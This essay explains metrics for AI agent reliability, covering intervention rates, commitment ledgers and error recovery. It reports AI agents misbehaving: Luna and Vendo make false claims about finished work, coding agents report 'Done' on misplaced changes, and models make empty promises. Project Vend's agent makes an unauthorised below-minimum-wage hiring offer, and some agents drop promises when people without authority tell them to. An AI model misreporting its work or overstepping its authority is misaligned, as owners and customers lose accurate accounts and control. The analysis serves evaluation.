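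Waiting also makes a run look more autonomous. An agent that checks every five minutes for ten days makes 2,880 checks. Suppose the rest of the run took 100 steps (an invented figure) and each check counts as another step. With five interventions, the autonomy index is 95% without the checks, 99.1% with a check every half hour and 99.8% with one every five minutes. Counting interventions per hour has the same problem. Five interventions in ten days is one every two days, but for most of that time the agent was only waiting for Apple.

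### Does the rate measure the agent or its supervisor?

People can only step in when they notice a problem, and they sometimes step in when there isn't one. The number of interventions is therefore

interventions = problems × share that the supervisor catches + unnecessary interventions

Suppose an agent causes ten problems in 240 hours that require intervention. An owner who watches constantly catches eight of them and also intervenes four times unnecessarily, for a total of 12 interventions. An owner who checks once a day catches three and never intervenes unnecessarily. The same agent appears to need help every 20 hours in the first owner's record and every 80 hours in the second's.

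In Anthropic's data, people with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work it does between starting and stopping. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, but they also let it act without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

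Counting only interruptions would make the agent appear to do worse with experienced users, while counting only approvals would make it appear to do better. Experienced users may interrupt more partly because they bring harder tasks. They also get more work out of each instruction. In the study of expertise, a typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, while one from an expert led to about twelve.

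The product's settings also affect the number of interventions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), manual approval stopped being the default for several types of subscription in August 2026. Such a change can sharply reduce approvals even if the model stays the same. The number of approvals is also a poor guide to how closely people are supervising. Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read the plans much more carefully.

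A low rate can also mean that supervision has become impractical. For agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that checking every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The lower figure therefore probably doesn't mean that agents need less help with harder work.

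For these reasons, Anthropic describes autonomy as something the model, the user and the product create together. The intervention rate is still useful, however. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Less attentive supervision could explain the fall in interventions, but it would not normally make more tasks succeed. Together, the two figures are fairly good evidence of improvement, although some of it may have come from staff learning to use the tool.

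An owner who wants to know how much work a shop will create can use the intervention rate without adjustment, provided the same people keep supervising the shop. A fair comparison of two agents requires the same supervisors, checking at the same times and following the same rules for when to step in. It also requires a record of all the help each agent receives, including informal help such as people gave agents in AI Village's chat.

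The evaluator can also have someone read the log afterwards and count the problems that called for an intervention, whether or not anyone made one. In the example of the two owners, a reviewer who found all ten problems would report one problem every 24 hours for both owners. This method would also have counted the invented phone number. However, reviewers miss problems too, and interventions change what happens next. An owner who cancels one bad order may prevent three later problems that would appear in the relaxed owner's log.

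### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

California had used a similar measure for a decade. Companies testing self-driving cars on its roads had to report each year how many miles the cars had driven and how often they left autonomous mode, which the rules called a disengagement. Automotive Fleet quotes a Google report in which one type of disengagement fell from one every 785 miles in late 2014 to one every 5,318 miles a year later. According to The Drive, Waymo, Google's former car project, had 63 disengagements in 352,545 miles in 2017, or one every 5,596 miles.

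Delphi, a car-parts maker, reported 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles in an earlier year, or one every 18 miles, which is over 300 times Waymo's rate. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* lists construction zones, heavy traffic and poor lane markings among Delphi's reasons for the disengagements. Some of the gap may therefore reflect where the cars drove and how readily their drivers took over.

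California defined a disengagement as a case where the technology had failed or safety required a person to take control, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In practice, the disengagement reports covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The DMV concluded that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety and abolished them in April 2026. Under the old system, a company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

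The new rules require several separate counts, along with total miles driven:

- **Takeovers after a system failure.** These include only cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) has companies record every cause that applies, such as software, hardware, weather or other road users.
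- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. Companies report how many minutes it stood there.
- **Hard braking.** During tests on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, companies report sudden braking above a fixed threshold.

Evaluators of AI agents could use much of this. Immobilisations correspond to rescues, and recording how long the agent was stuck distinguishes a shop that stopped for five minutes from one that stood idle all weekend. Hard braking is useful because the car's sensors can detect it whether or not the driver is paying attention. Software could similarly count refunds or payments that the bank rejected in a shop.

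The narrower definition requires a company to decide whether a takeover was a response to a system failure, and the company has an interest in deciding that it wasn't. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, praised the old reports as the only way for the public to learn what companies were doing on its roads. However, the new rules extend reporting to cars in commercial service, which the disengagement reports never covered. For AI agents, it is probably safest to publish a log of every intervention alongside the narrower count, so that outsiders can check how the evaluator classified each one.

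### Neglect tolerance in robotics

Robotics researchers approached the problem from the other side, by asking how long a person can ignore a robot. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect tolerance as a measure of how a robot's effectiveness declines after its user stops paying attention. The neglect time is how long it takes to fall below an acceptable minimum. They combine this with interaction effort, roughly the time a person needs to get the robot working well again:

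attention demand = interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect time)

In run A above, people intervened 12 times for 20 minutes each. If the agent needed attention whenever someone intervened, the average neglect time was 19 hours and 40 minutes. The attention demand is then 20 minutes out of every 20 hours, or 1/60, which equals one human minute per hour of operation.

Fan-out, the inverse of attention demand, estimates how many robots one person can manage. Run A's fan-out is 60, but that assumes the person works around the clock. Someone working eight hours a day could manage at most 20 such shops, and only if problems could wait until the next morning. Run B's fan-out of 300 is even less realistic, because 300 shops would together need an intervention every two minutes. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) treat fan-out as an upper limit in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction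 Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. They note that a person returning to a robot needs time to understand what it has been doing, and its performance may keep falling in the meantime.

Olsen and Goodrich measured neglect time in two ways. In the first, they gave a robot a random goal and timed how long it remained effective without help. In the second, they watched people use the robot and stopped timing when it became ineffective or the person gave another instruction, whichever came first. The second measurement depended partly on trust, because people who didn't trust the robot stepped in sooner. Timing the robot alone avoids this problem and suggests a useful test for AI agents, in which people stop helping and measure how long the results stay good.

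Suppose an owner stops helping a shopkeeping agent, apart from restocking. The agent fills 75% of staff requests on each of the first five days, 68% on each of the next four, and 58% on day ten. The neglect time is nine days if the owner accepts 60%, but five if the owner wants at least 70%. The evaluator has to set the minimum acceptable rate before the test, for the same reason as the severity threshold for a serious failure. The owner also needs safeguards such as a spending limit, because an agent can do a lot of damage in nine days.

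Olsen and Goodrich also point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, since it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Likewise, a shop owner could safely ignore an agent that places one order a month, but the shop would run out of stock. A long neglect time is therefore good only if the agent gets enough done. Some owners may not want a long neglect time. *Workflow Complexity for Collaborative Interactions* (2017) gives the example of medical staff, who may prefer a less independent agent. A pharmacy that requires a person to approve every order will have a high intervention rate, and reducing it would make the pharmacy less safe.

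## Commitments kept

The intervention rate measures how much work an agent creates for its owner. Customers, suppliers and staff care more about whether the agent keeps its commitments to them, and it can break many of these commitments without the owner noticing. An evaluator can list the agent's commitments and count how many it keeps.

### What counts as a commitment?

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment by who owes the action, to whom, what the action is, on what condition, by when, and what would cancel it. Suppose a shopkeeping agent tells a customer, Maya, that it will put six cartons of oat milk in the fridge by Friday if the supplier has any. If the supplier has run out, or Maya says she no longer wants the milk, the agent can leave the fridge unstocked without breaking its commitment.

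Plans, forecasts and claims about finished work can sound similar, but the evaluator has to check them against different things. These examples come from real shops.

| Statement | Kind | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend's agent said it would deliver goods in person | Commitment | What the customers received |
| Luna wrote an attendance policy for Andon Market | Plan | What Luna did about lateness |
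| Luna said the shop could make a profit in three months | Forecast | The accounts three months later |
| Luna said it had ordered tea from a particular supplier | Claim about finished work | The order records |

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports Luna's April 2026 profit forecast, which the shop's founders thought was unlikely to come true. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) still described the shop as losing money fast. Luna was wrong, but it hadn't promised a profit, so the mistake is better evidence of poor forecasting than of unreliability.

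Luna made a false claim about the past when it told a reporter by phone about a tea order. Minutes later it emailed to admit that the shop doesn't sell tea, according to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*. Luna also wrote that its work included "signing the lease", but a human had signed it. *World's first AI store manager* also credits Luna with the lease, but NBC News quotes an Andon Labs employee who says the signature legally required a person. The rent is therefore better treated as a cost set by the owners.

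False claims about finished work need their own count because people stop checking on a job they believe is done. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the false claims overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had put them in the wrong place.

Agents sometimes make promises they have no way to keep. Anthropic reports that Project Vend's agent said it would make its deliveries wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's software would let it do what it says. They asked four small open models for things like a reminder the next morning, without giving them any way to act later. In 45.9% of replies, the models promised to do it anyway or said that they had already done it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%.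 The automatic checker tends to flag too many replies, so after allowing for this, Tang and colleagues put the small models' rate at at least 31.5%. An evaluator can record an empty promise as broken on the day the agent makes it.

### A ledger of 40 promises

To build a ledger, someone reads the agent's messages, records each commitment with its parts, and updates the commitment's status as events happen. This invented ledger covers eight weeks at a snack shop.

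| State | Rule | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Done by the due date | 22 |
| Late | Done within a week after the due date | 6 |
| Broken | Not done within that week | 4 |
| Released | Cancelled in time by the person owed | 3 |
| Not yet due | Due after the ledger closes | 5 |

At least three rates can come from this ledger, and each answers a different question.

| Rate | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
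| 22/40 | 55% | How much of everything the agent promised has it delivered on time so far? |
| 22/32 | 69% | When a promise falls due, how often does the agent keep it on time? |
| 28/32 | 88% | How often do people get what the agent promised, even if it's up to a week late? |

The 55% is a poor measure of reliability because it counts released promises and promises not yet due as failures. If the agent made ten more promises on the last day, the rate would drop to 44%, even though the agent had broken no more promises. Someone planning around a delivery date needs the 69%, but the 88% is enough for someone who can wait.

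The five promises not yet due are censored, like runs that end before a failure. If the agent keeps them all on time, its on-time rate will be 27/37, or 73%. If it keeps none on time, the rate will be 22/37, or 59%. A rate measured early can be too high if the agent's hardest promises are due last. Even without this problem, the 32 promises already due give a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 82%, assuming that the promises are independent.

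A one-week grace period doesn't suit every promise. For example, sandwiches for a Tuesday lunch are useless if they arrive on Wednesday. It seems best to record a final deadline for each promise when the agent makes it.

A language model can do the first reading, but it will miss some promises. In Tang and colleagues' tests, 94% of the replies that a model flagged as containing a commitment did contain one, but the model flagged only 69% of the replies in which people found one. Asking customers what they are still waiting for would catch some of the missed promises.

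The agent's own notes are a worse source. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial at Fortune in which about 25 editors and reporters asked the purchasing agent Vendo to buy items for people attending a conference. Vendo's notes contained false entries for items it hadn't yet bought, so a ledger copied from them would have marked those orders as filled before they were.

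A ledger based on deliveries would mark these promises as kept, because Vendo's last-minute purchases arrived just in time. That is accurate, but it hides how close the agent came to failing all the recipients at once. Recording how long before the deadline each item arrived would show this. The number of promises open at the same time also matters. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that the agent is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel, so the share of promises it keeps in a quiet month may not hold in a busy one.

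### Forgotten promises and false releases

An agent that intends to keep a promise still has to remember it at the right time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this over a simulated week in which agents had to carry out delayed tasks while busy with something else. The best agent, based on GPT-5.4, scored 65.1% on F1, which penalises both missing a task that is due and doing one that isn't.

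Cancelled promises are harder to handle. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) put six models in a simulated office chat. In a typical episode, the assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final. Alice or someone else may later cancel the request. Even when nobody cancelled, the models failed to carry out 8% to 64% of promises, partly because one kind of request left out information they needed.

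Only Alice, or someone she or the company authorises, can release the assistant from its promise. Without instructions about this, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69% of runs after Alice had cancelled it. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did so, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague with no authority told it to.

If an agent books a room after being released from its promise to do so, the evaluator should leave the promise marked as released and count the unwanted booking as a separate error. A simple ledger would show the promise as kept.

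Wei and colleagues also let five of the models keep their own ledgers. Qwen3.5-9B then carried out released promises in 6% of runs, down from 67%. But when someone without authority cancelled a promise, the models recorded it as released in 42% to 85% of runs. A written rule about who may cancel cut this to 1% for Qwen3.8-27B, but the rate was still 46% for Qwen3.5-9B.

False releases also inflate the rates. If the snack shop agent wrongly recorded its four broken promises as released, its on-time rate would rise from 69% to 79% (22/28). An evaluator should accept a release only with a message from someone entitled to give it.

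### On time by which date?

Supermarket suppliers have a similar measure, called on-time-in-full, but Supply Chain Dive notes that companies each define it in their own way. The Consumer Brands Association's *Defining ‘On-time, In-full’ in the Consumer Sector* proposes counting the cases that arrive by the requested date, excluding extra cases and wrong products, and dividing by the number ordered.

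Supply Chain 247's *What Does ‘On-Time, In-Full’ in the Consumer-Goods Supply Chain Sector Mean?* raises the question of whether to count whole orders, individual products or cases. Suppose a customer orders ten cases each of five drinks, and everything arrives on time except five cases of lemonade. The supplier scores 90% by cases, 80% by products and 0% by orders. An agent's promise to stock five drinks could likewise count as one commitment or five, so the ledger needs a rule for splitting promises, set before the run starts.

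The choice of date matters even more. If Maya asks for oat milk by Tuesday, the agent promises it by Friday, and it arrives on Thursday, the agent has kept its promise but missed her deadline.

Project Vend shows why both dates are useful. In the first phase, the agent quoted over-optimistic delivery times. Anthropic then made it check prices and delivery times before quoting, which tended to make the quoted prices higher and waits longer, but more realistic. Suppose ten deliveries take between six and nine days. If the agent promises each in five days, all ten are late, and if it promises ten days, all are on time, although nothing arrives sooner. The realistic date still helps customers decide whether to buy elsewhere. But an agent judged only by its on-time rate could score well by promising every delivery in a month. An evaluator should therefore also report the average promised wait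 and how often the agent met the date the customer asked for.

Builders use a measure called percent plan complete. Project Production Institute's *Percent Plan Complete PPC* defines it as the number of tasks completed in a period divided by the number planned, with no credit for partly finished work. The Lean Construction Institute describes the weekly plan as a list of tasks that the people doing the work have promised to complete. The measure is therefore similar to the 22/32 in the snack shop's ledger.

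Irby's *Higher Scores Aren't Always Better* reports that crews completed an average of 54% of their weekly tasks as planned when researchers first studied this in the late 1990s. The snack shop's 69% may be respectable by human standards, although a building crew often has to wait for other trades to finish. Irby warns against simply aiming for a higher score. According to a presentation from the Project Production Institute (2015), productivity rises with the score only if crews commit to tasks that are ready to start and properly defined and sized. Otherwise, a crew could score 100% by promising very little.

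### Agents that promise little or speak vaguely

Agents can raise their on-time rate by making fewer promises. Suppose two agents each get 50 requests. One makes 32 promises and keeps 22 on time, while the other makes 5 and keeps them all. The cautious agent has a perfect on-time rate, but it served 5 customers while the other served 22. An agent that promises nothing has no on-time rate, because the calculation would divide zero by zero.

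The remedy is to report how many requests the agent received and how many it turned down. Tang and colleagues similarly always report the failure rate alongside the share of feasible requests that the model refused. In their tests, telling the small models not to promise any later action they hadn't scheduled cut failures by 4.4 percentage points when the models had a scheduling tool, but raised unnecessary refusals by 8.8 points. Many owners would consider that a bad trade.

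An agent can also avoid a bad score by making vague promises. When Project Vend's agent told a customer it would keep a request for soft drinks in mind, it committed to almost nothing. Such replies don't belong in the ledger, but an evaluator can count them separately, since a customer may hear them as a yes. "I'll get it soon" does belong in the ledger because it names an action. The evaluator could give it a default deadline, such as one week, and have two people check which replies qualify.

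### Promises the agent should not have made

Some promises are mistakes even if the agent keeps them. After a report of shoplifting, Project Vend's agent asked a staff member to act as its security officer and offered $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone and backed down when another employee pointed this out. Nobody had accepted the offer, so it probably wasn't yet a commitment. If someone accepts such an offer, the ledger should record both that the promise was unauthorised and whether the worker was paid.

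An agent can also make promises that depend on someone else. Luna booked an internet installation at Andon Market for 8 a.m. on a Sunday, then asked an Andon Labs employee to be there. If the employee went, the ledger would show a kept appointment, but she would deserve most of the credit.

An agent should occasionally break a promise. Project Vend's agents were ready to agree a fixed price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January, until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The AI manager cancelled the plan and apologised. Counting this as an ordinary broken promise would penalise the agent for doing the right thing. It seems fairer to record an error in making the promise and a justified withdrawal. But the evaluator needs a narrow rule for which withdrawals are justified, for example only those where keeping the promise would be illegal or dangerous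 and the agent says so promptly. Otherwise an agent could excuse breaking any promise that became inconvenient.

The reason for a breach matters too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models play simple games in which each player announces a move and then chooses one in private. The models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of cases, but the researchers had written the announcements and the rules set no penalty for ignoring them. The result is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would treat a delivery date it had given a customer.

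Their way of sorting breaches is more useful for a ledger. They record whether breaking the promise helped the player and whether it hurt the group. An agent that forgets a refund and one that withholds it to save money have both broken a promise, but the owner should worry much more about the second.

### Ninety-nine snacks and one lunch

Suppose an agent keeps 99 promises to stock $5 snacks and breaks one to provide a $2,000 conference lunch. It kept 99% of its promises by count, but about 20% by value ($495 of $2,495).

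The weighted rate, by contrast, can hide many small broken promises. An agent that provided the lunch but broke all 99 small promises would score 80%, despite disappointing 99 people. An evaluator can publish both rates and list every broken promise worth more than an amount set before the run. Price is only a rough guide to harm, since a missing $3 adapter can stop a speaker from showing any slides. It is also worth asking people how the broken promises affected them.

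## Error recovery

An agent that orders the wrong goods can still keep its promise to the customer if it notices the mistake in time and orders the right ones. Its owner needs to know how often the agent corrects its mistakes and how long that takes.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to AI agents. A fault is a possible cause of an error, and an error is a deviation in the system's state. A failure occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it is supposed to.

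Suppose a supplier starts selling cola in packs of 12 instead of 24, and an agent running a shop overlooks the email about it. That oversight is the fault. The agent's notes now show twice as much cola on order as will arrive, which is the error. On Thursday the fridge is empty, which is the failure.

To recover, the agent first has to detect that something is wrong, perhaps because a stock count doesn't match its notes. It then has to respond, for example with a rush order. Finally, it has to correct the wrong pack size in its notes and deal with the effects of the error, such as customers still waiting for cola. If it sends the rush order but doesn't correct its notes, the fridge will soon be empty again.

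### Recovery rate, time to recovery and availability

The recovery rate is the number of errors repaired divided by the number of errors, so it depends heavily on which errors the evaluator counts. If an agent makes 50 errors, notices 20 and repairs 15, its recovery rate is 30% when the evaluator counts every error and 75% when the evaluator counts only the errors the agent noticed.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
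|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20/50 | 40% |
| Repair of noticed errors | 15/20 | 75% |
| Repair of all errors | 15/50 | 30% |

The last rate is the product of the other two. A developer working on the agent's repair skills might want the 75%, but an owner has to deal with all 35 unrepaired errors and needs the 30%.

An agent's log doesn't list errors the agent never noticed, so someone else has to search for them. If an agent makes 50 errors, notices 20 and fixes 15, the recovery rate calculated from its log is 15/20, or 75%, but the true rate is 15/50, or 30%. A hurried reviewer who finds only 10 of the 30 unnoticed errors would calculate 15/30, or 50%, so a careless search makes the agent look better. The evaluator should also record who made each repair, because repairs made by a human don't count as recoveries by the agent.

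Average time to recovery, or recovery latency, leaves out errors that the agent never repaired. If an agent makes 50 errors and repairs 15 of them, taking two hours per repair on average, that average excludes the other 35. A survival curve can include them as censored cases.

Availability combines time to failure with time to repair:

availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)

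Availability doesn't show how often an agent stops. A shop that runs for 19 days on average before it stops, and takes one day to restart, would be available 95% of the time. So would a shop that repeatedly runs for 19 hours and then stops for one. An owner who has to restart the agent by hand would much prefer the first shop because it needs far fewer restarts.

Availability works well for a web server, which is usually either up or down, but an agent can keep running while doing its job wrong. Project Vend's agent kept answering customers while it told them to pay into an account that didn't exist, so a measure of whether it was running would have missed the problem. The evaluator therefore has to define "working" as doing the job correctly, and start timing the repair when the service goes wrong. Suppose a shop runs correctly for 16 days on average, then overcharges customers from Monday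 until Friday, and the agent notices on Thursday. Timing the repair from Monday gives four days and an availability of 80%, whereas timing it from Thursday gives one day and 94%.

### Why one study finds no recoveries and another finds 91%

Wang and colleagues had Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. The original fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven runs. An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 31% of runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another try, but none of these responses fully removed the wrong state. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

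The agents fully recovered from some errors, even in runs that failed. All 95 runs did fail, and for each one Claude recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. An error that the agents had completely removed could hardly have caused the failure, so this method all but rules out finding a full recovery. The evidence of recovery comes from comparing Claude's records with human labels. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the decisive mistake that human labellers had picked. In most of these, the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and a different one caused the failure.

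A model, Claude, also did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have no human annotations of the same kind to compare it with. Their best check uses the 88 runs in which humans had labelled the mistake. In 59% of those runs, the step Claude marked as the mistake's origin was within one step of the human label.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) covers 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, with labels drafted by a model and then checked and finalised by people. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Signs of trouble appeared about equally often in both groups, but agents responded to them in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones, where a response counted only if it came before recovery became impossible. Some of the gap may come from this method, because a successful run never reaches that point and so gives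 the agent longer to respond.

The recovery rate was much higher with Wink, a system at Meta. Its model periodically checks a coding agent's log for misbehaviour, such as loops, failed tool calls or ignored instructions, and inserts advice when it finds any. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents recovered in 90.93% of runs with one intervention and 79.07% of runs with several.

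| | Wang and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 95 failures | 10,554 in which the monitor stepped in |
| Errors counted | Those that led to the failure | Misbehaviour that the monitor detected |
| Who had to notice | The agents or their tools | The monitor |
| Meaning of recovery | The wrong state is gone | The misbehaviour stops and work moves forward |
| Result | 0% | 91% after one intervention, 79% after several |

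An agent could pass the second test and fail the first. Suppose it keeps rereading a file because it wrongly believes the answer is there. After Wink's advice, it moves on to another file, which it also wrongly believes contains the answer. A model judge that sees the next 15 steps could reasonably call this a recovery, even if the run later fails.

The 91% recovery rate is also inflated for other reasons. It excludes runs where the first piece of advice didn't work and the monitor stepped in again, because those runs are counted in the group with several interventions. The recovery rate across both groups is 85%. When people checked some of the judge's verdicts, they agreed with about 86% of the recoveries it reported, although it may have missed others.

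Some agents would have recovered without advice. Nanda and colleagues found that the monitor flagged misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks in runs where it gave advice, and 18.6% in runs where it only watched. The reduction of about a fifth is a real improvement, but much more modest than "91% recovered" might suggest.

### Agents that make many easy errors

GraceBench, a test of agents that operate phone apps, defines the denominator of its recovery rate more carefully. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) mapped the screens of ten apps and marked the routes to the goal of each of 169 tasks. A recovery opportunity begins when the agent leaves those routes, and the agent recovers if it returns to one.

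Suppose an agent strays four times. It returns after one step, two steps and four steps, and once never returns. Its recovery success rate is 3/4, or 75%, and its average latency, over the successful returns only, is 2.3 steps. GraceBench also combines the two into a score called recovery ability, which gives each return 1 divided by the number of steps it took and gives zero for no return:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 0) / 4 = 0.44

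These figures exclude runs in which the agent never strays, which seems right. Scoring those runs as perfect recoveries would reward the agent for avoiding errors, which the error rate already measures, and scoring them as zero would penalize it for avoiding them.

The drawback of leaving them out is that each agent is then judged on a different set of errors. These results are for tasks with detailed instructions.

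| Model | Tasks completed | Steps that left the route | Recovery success | Recovery ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 12% | 56% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 19% | 81% | 0.70 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10% | 51% | 79% | 0.60 |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks of the eleven models but had the lowest recovery ability. It may be bad at recovering, or it may make so few errors that most of them occur in difficult places. UI-TARS, a small model built for operating screens, may often make errors that one tap on "back" can fix. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery scores depend on how hard the errors are to recover from.

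Recovery rates can mislead when errors differ in severity. In an invented example, agent A makes 90 typing slips, which it fixes at once, and ten serious errors, which it never fixes. Agent B makes only ten errors, all serious, and fixes five. Agent A has a recovery rate of 90% and agent B 50%, although agent B is clearly better. The number of unrepaired errors per week would show this (ten against five, if both ran for a week), as would a separate recovery rate for each level of severity.

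Recovering from wrong turns doesn't guarantee a good result. In 1,301 GraceBench runs, agents recovered from every wrong turn, but they completed the task in only 408 (31%).

### Clean success and repaired success

A completion rate doesn't distinguish an agent that makes no errors from one that makes several and fixes them. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 40 tasks for models that control a simulated robot arm, does. Each task has a hidden trap that makes the obvious approach fail, such as a lock that turns the wrong way. Each model got up to three attempts at 120 versions of these tasks.

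| Model | Clean success | Repaired during first attempt | Succeeded on a later attempt | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.7% | 43.3% | 36.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.3% | 23.3% | 27.5% | 45.8% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 succeed on the first attempt about equally often, at 50% and 47.5%, but Opus succeeds cleanly more than twice as often. In the runs that weren't clean, Astra repaired its errors during the first attempt 46% of the time and Opus 38%. Opus might therefore be preferable for an agent that handles breakable goods, and Astra for one likely to meet many surprises. Clean success would presumably be much more common on ordinary tasks without traps.

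Success on a later attempt is weaker evidence of recovery, because an agent may get lucky the second time. Xie and colleagues therefore also gave the retries to an agent with no memory of the first attempt. On tasks that start again from the same scene, Astra's success rate rose from 45% after one attempt to 62% after three attempts without memory and 86% after three with memory. Only the difference of about 24 points between the last two rates is evidence that remembering the failure helped. In most of these tasks, the simulator also reset the scene between attempts, which a person would have to do in a real shop.

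The experiments also suggest adding diagnosis as a stage of recovery between detection and response, because Opus could usually carry out a repair but often didn't know what needed repairing. When Xie and colleagues restarted agents after failures caused by hidden shapes or physical properties, Opus succeeded 43% of the time if they told it only that it had failed and how large the measured error was, and 93% of the time if they revealed the hidden cause.

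### Waiting for errors or causing them

All the errors so far were the agents' own, which makes them realistic, but they can be slow to appear and they differ from agent to agent. The alternative is fault injection, where the evaluator causes a fault on purpose and watches what the agent does. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives the main argument for it, that every system then gets the same tasks and faults and must meet the same criteria.

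*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials of simulated tasks such as booking travel and trading shares. In most trials, one tool failed once. Agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error message, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked properly, so some of the 58.8% probably isn't real detection.

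Injecting faults also lets researchers measure what agents do without a fault. Kraishan counted a recovery if the agent ended in the same state as in a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, agents matched a fault-free run in 59.6% of trials, so the timeout made little difference. Removing a tool altogether had a clear effect, cutting the figure to 39.9%.

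Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, build the comparison into their measure:

fault robustness = success rate with faults / success rate without faults

The recovery score is an agent's completion rate with faults divided by its normal completion rate, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 76% with faults scores 0.95. Most of the 15 models scored close to the maximum. This could mean that the models recover well, or that the faults were easy to get around.

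Tests of recovery advice also need a comparison. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors, then checked the agents' required steps, their final replies, and the files and records they left behind. Some agents received advice on how to recover and others a neutral reminder. In the main test, the advice changed success rates by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points in three comparisons. On six new tasks, a revised version of the advice led to 161 correct results in 192 planned runs, compared with 142 with neutral feedback. Wink's trials compared advice with no message, so they can't show how much of the advice's benefit a simple reminder would have provided.

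The weakness of injection is that the evaluator chooses the faults. An agent may be good at recovering from a broken tool but poor at recovering from its own bad plan, or the reverse. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, tested every agent on the same set of mistakes, all taken from real agent runs. They collected failed runs by 12 computer-using agents and located the mistake that caused each failure. They then replayed each run up to that mistake, or a few steps past it, and handed control to the agent under test.

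Recovery was less likely after a longer delay. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46% of tasks when it took over one step after the mistake, but 34% when it took over five steps after. Recovery also depended on more than noticing the mistake. GPT-5.1 recognised it about a third of the time both on its own and when paired with Jedi, a model that specialises in locating things on the screen, but with a one-step delay it completed 17% of tasks alone and 44% with Jedi. A limitation is that the agent inherits somebody else's mistake, which may be easier or harder to spot than its own.

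A shop owner could combine these methods by logging natural errors during the run and replaying the worst of them, as Andon Labs did with its radio station. The owner could also inject faults, such as a supplier who doesn't answer, to test recovery from problems that haven't come up yet.

### Errors that cannot be undone

An agent can correct its own notes, but it can't unsend an email and may not be able to get a payment back. Often it can only compensate for the error, for example by sending a correction, as Luna did minutes after telling a reporter about a tea order that didn't exist.

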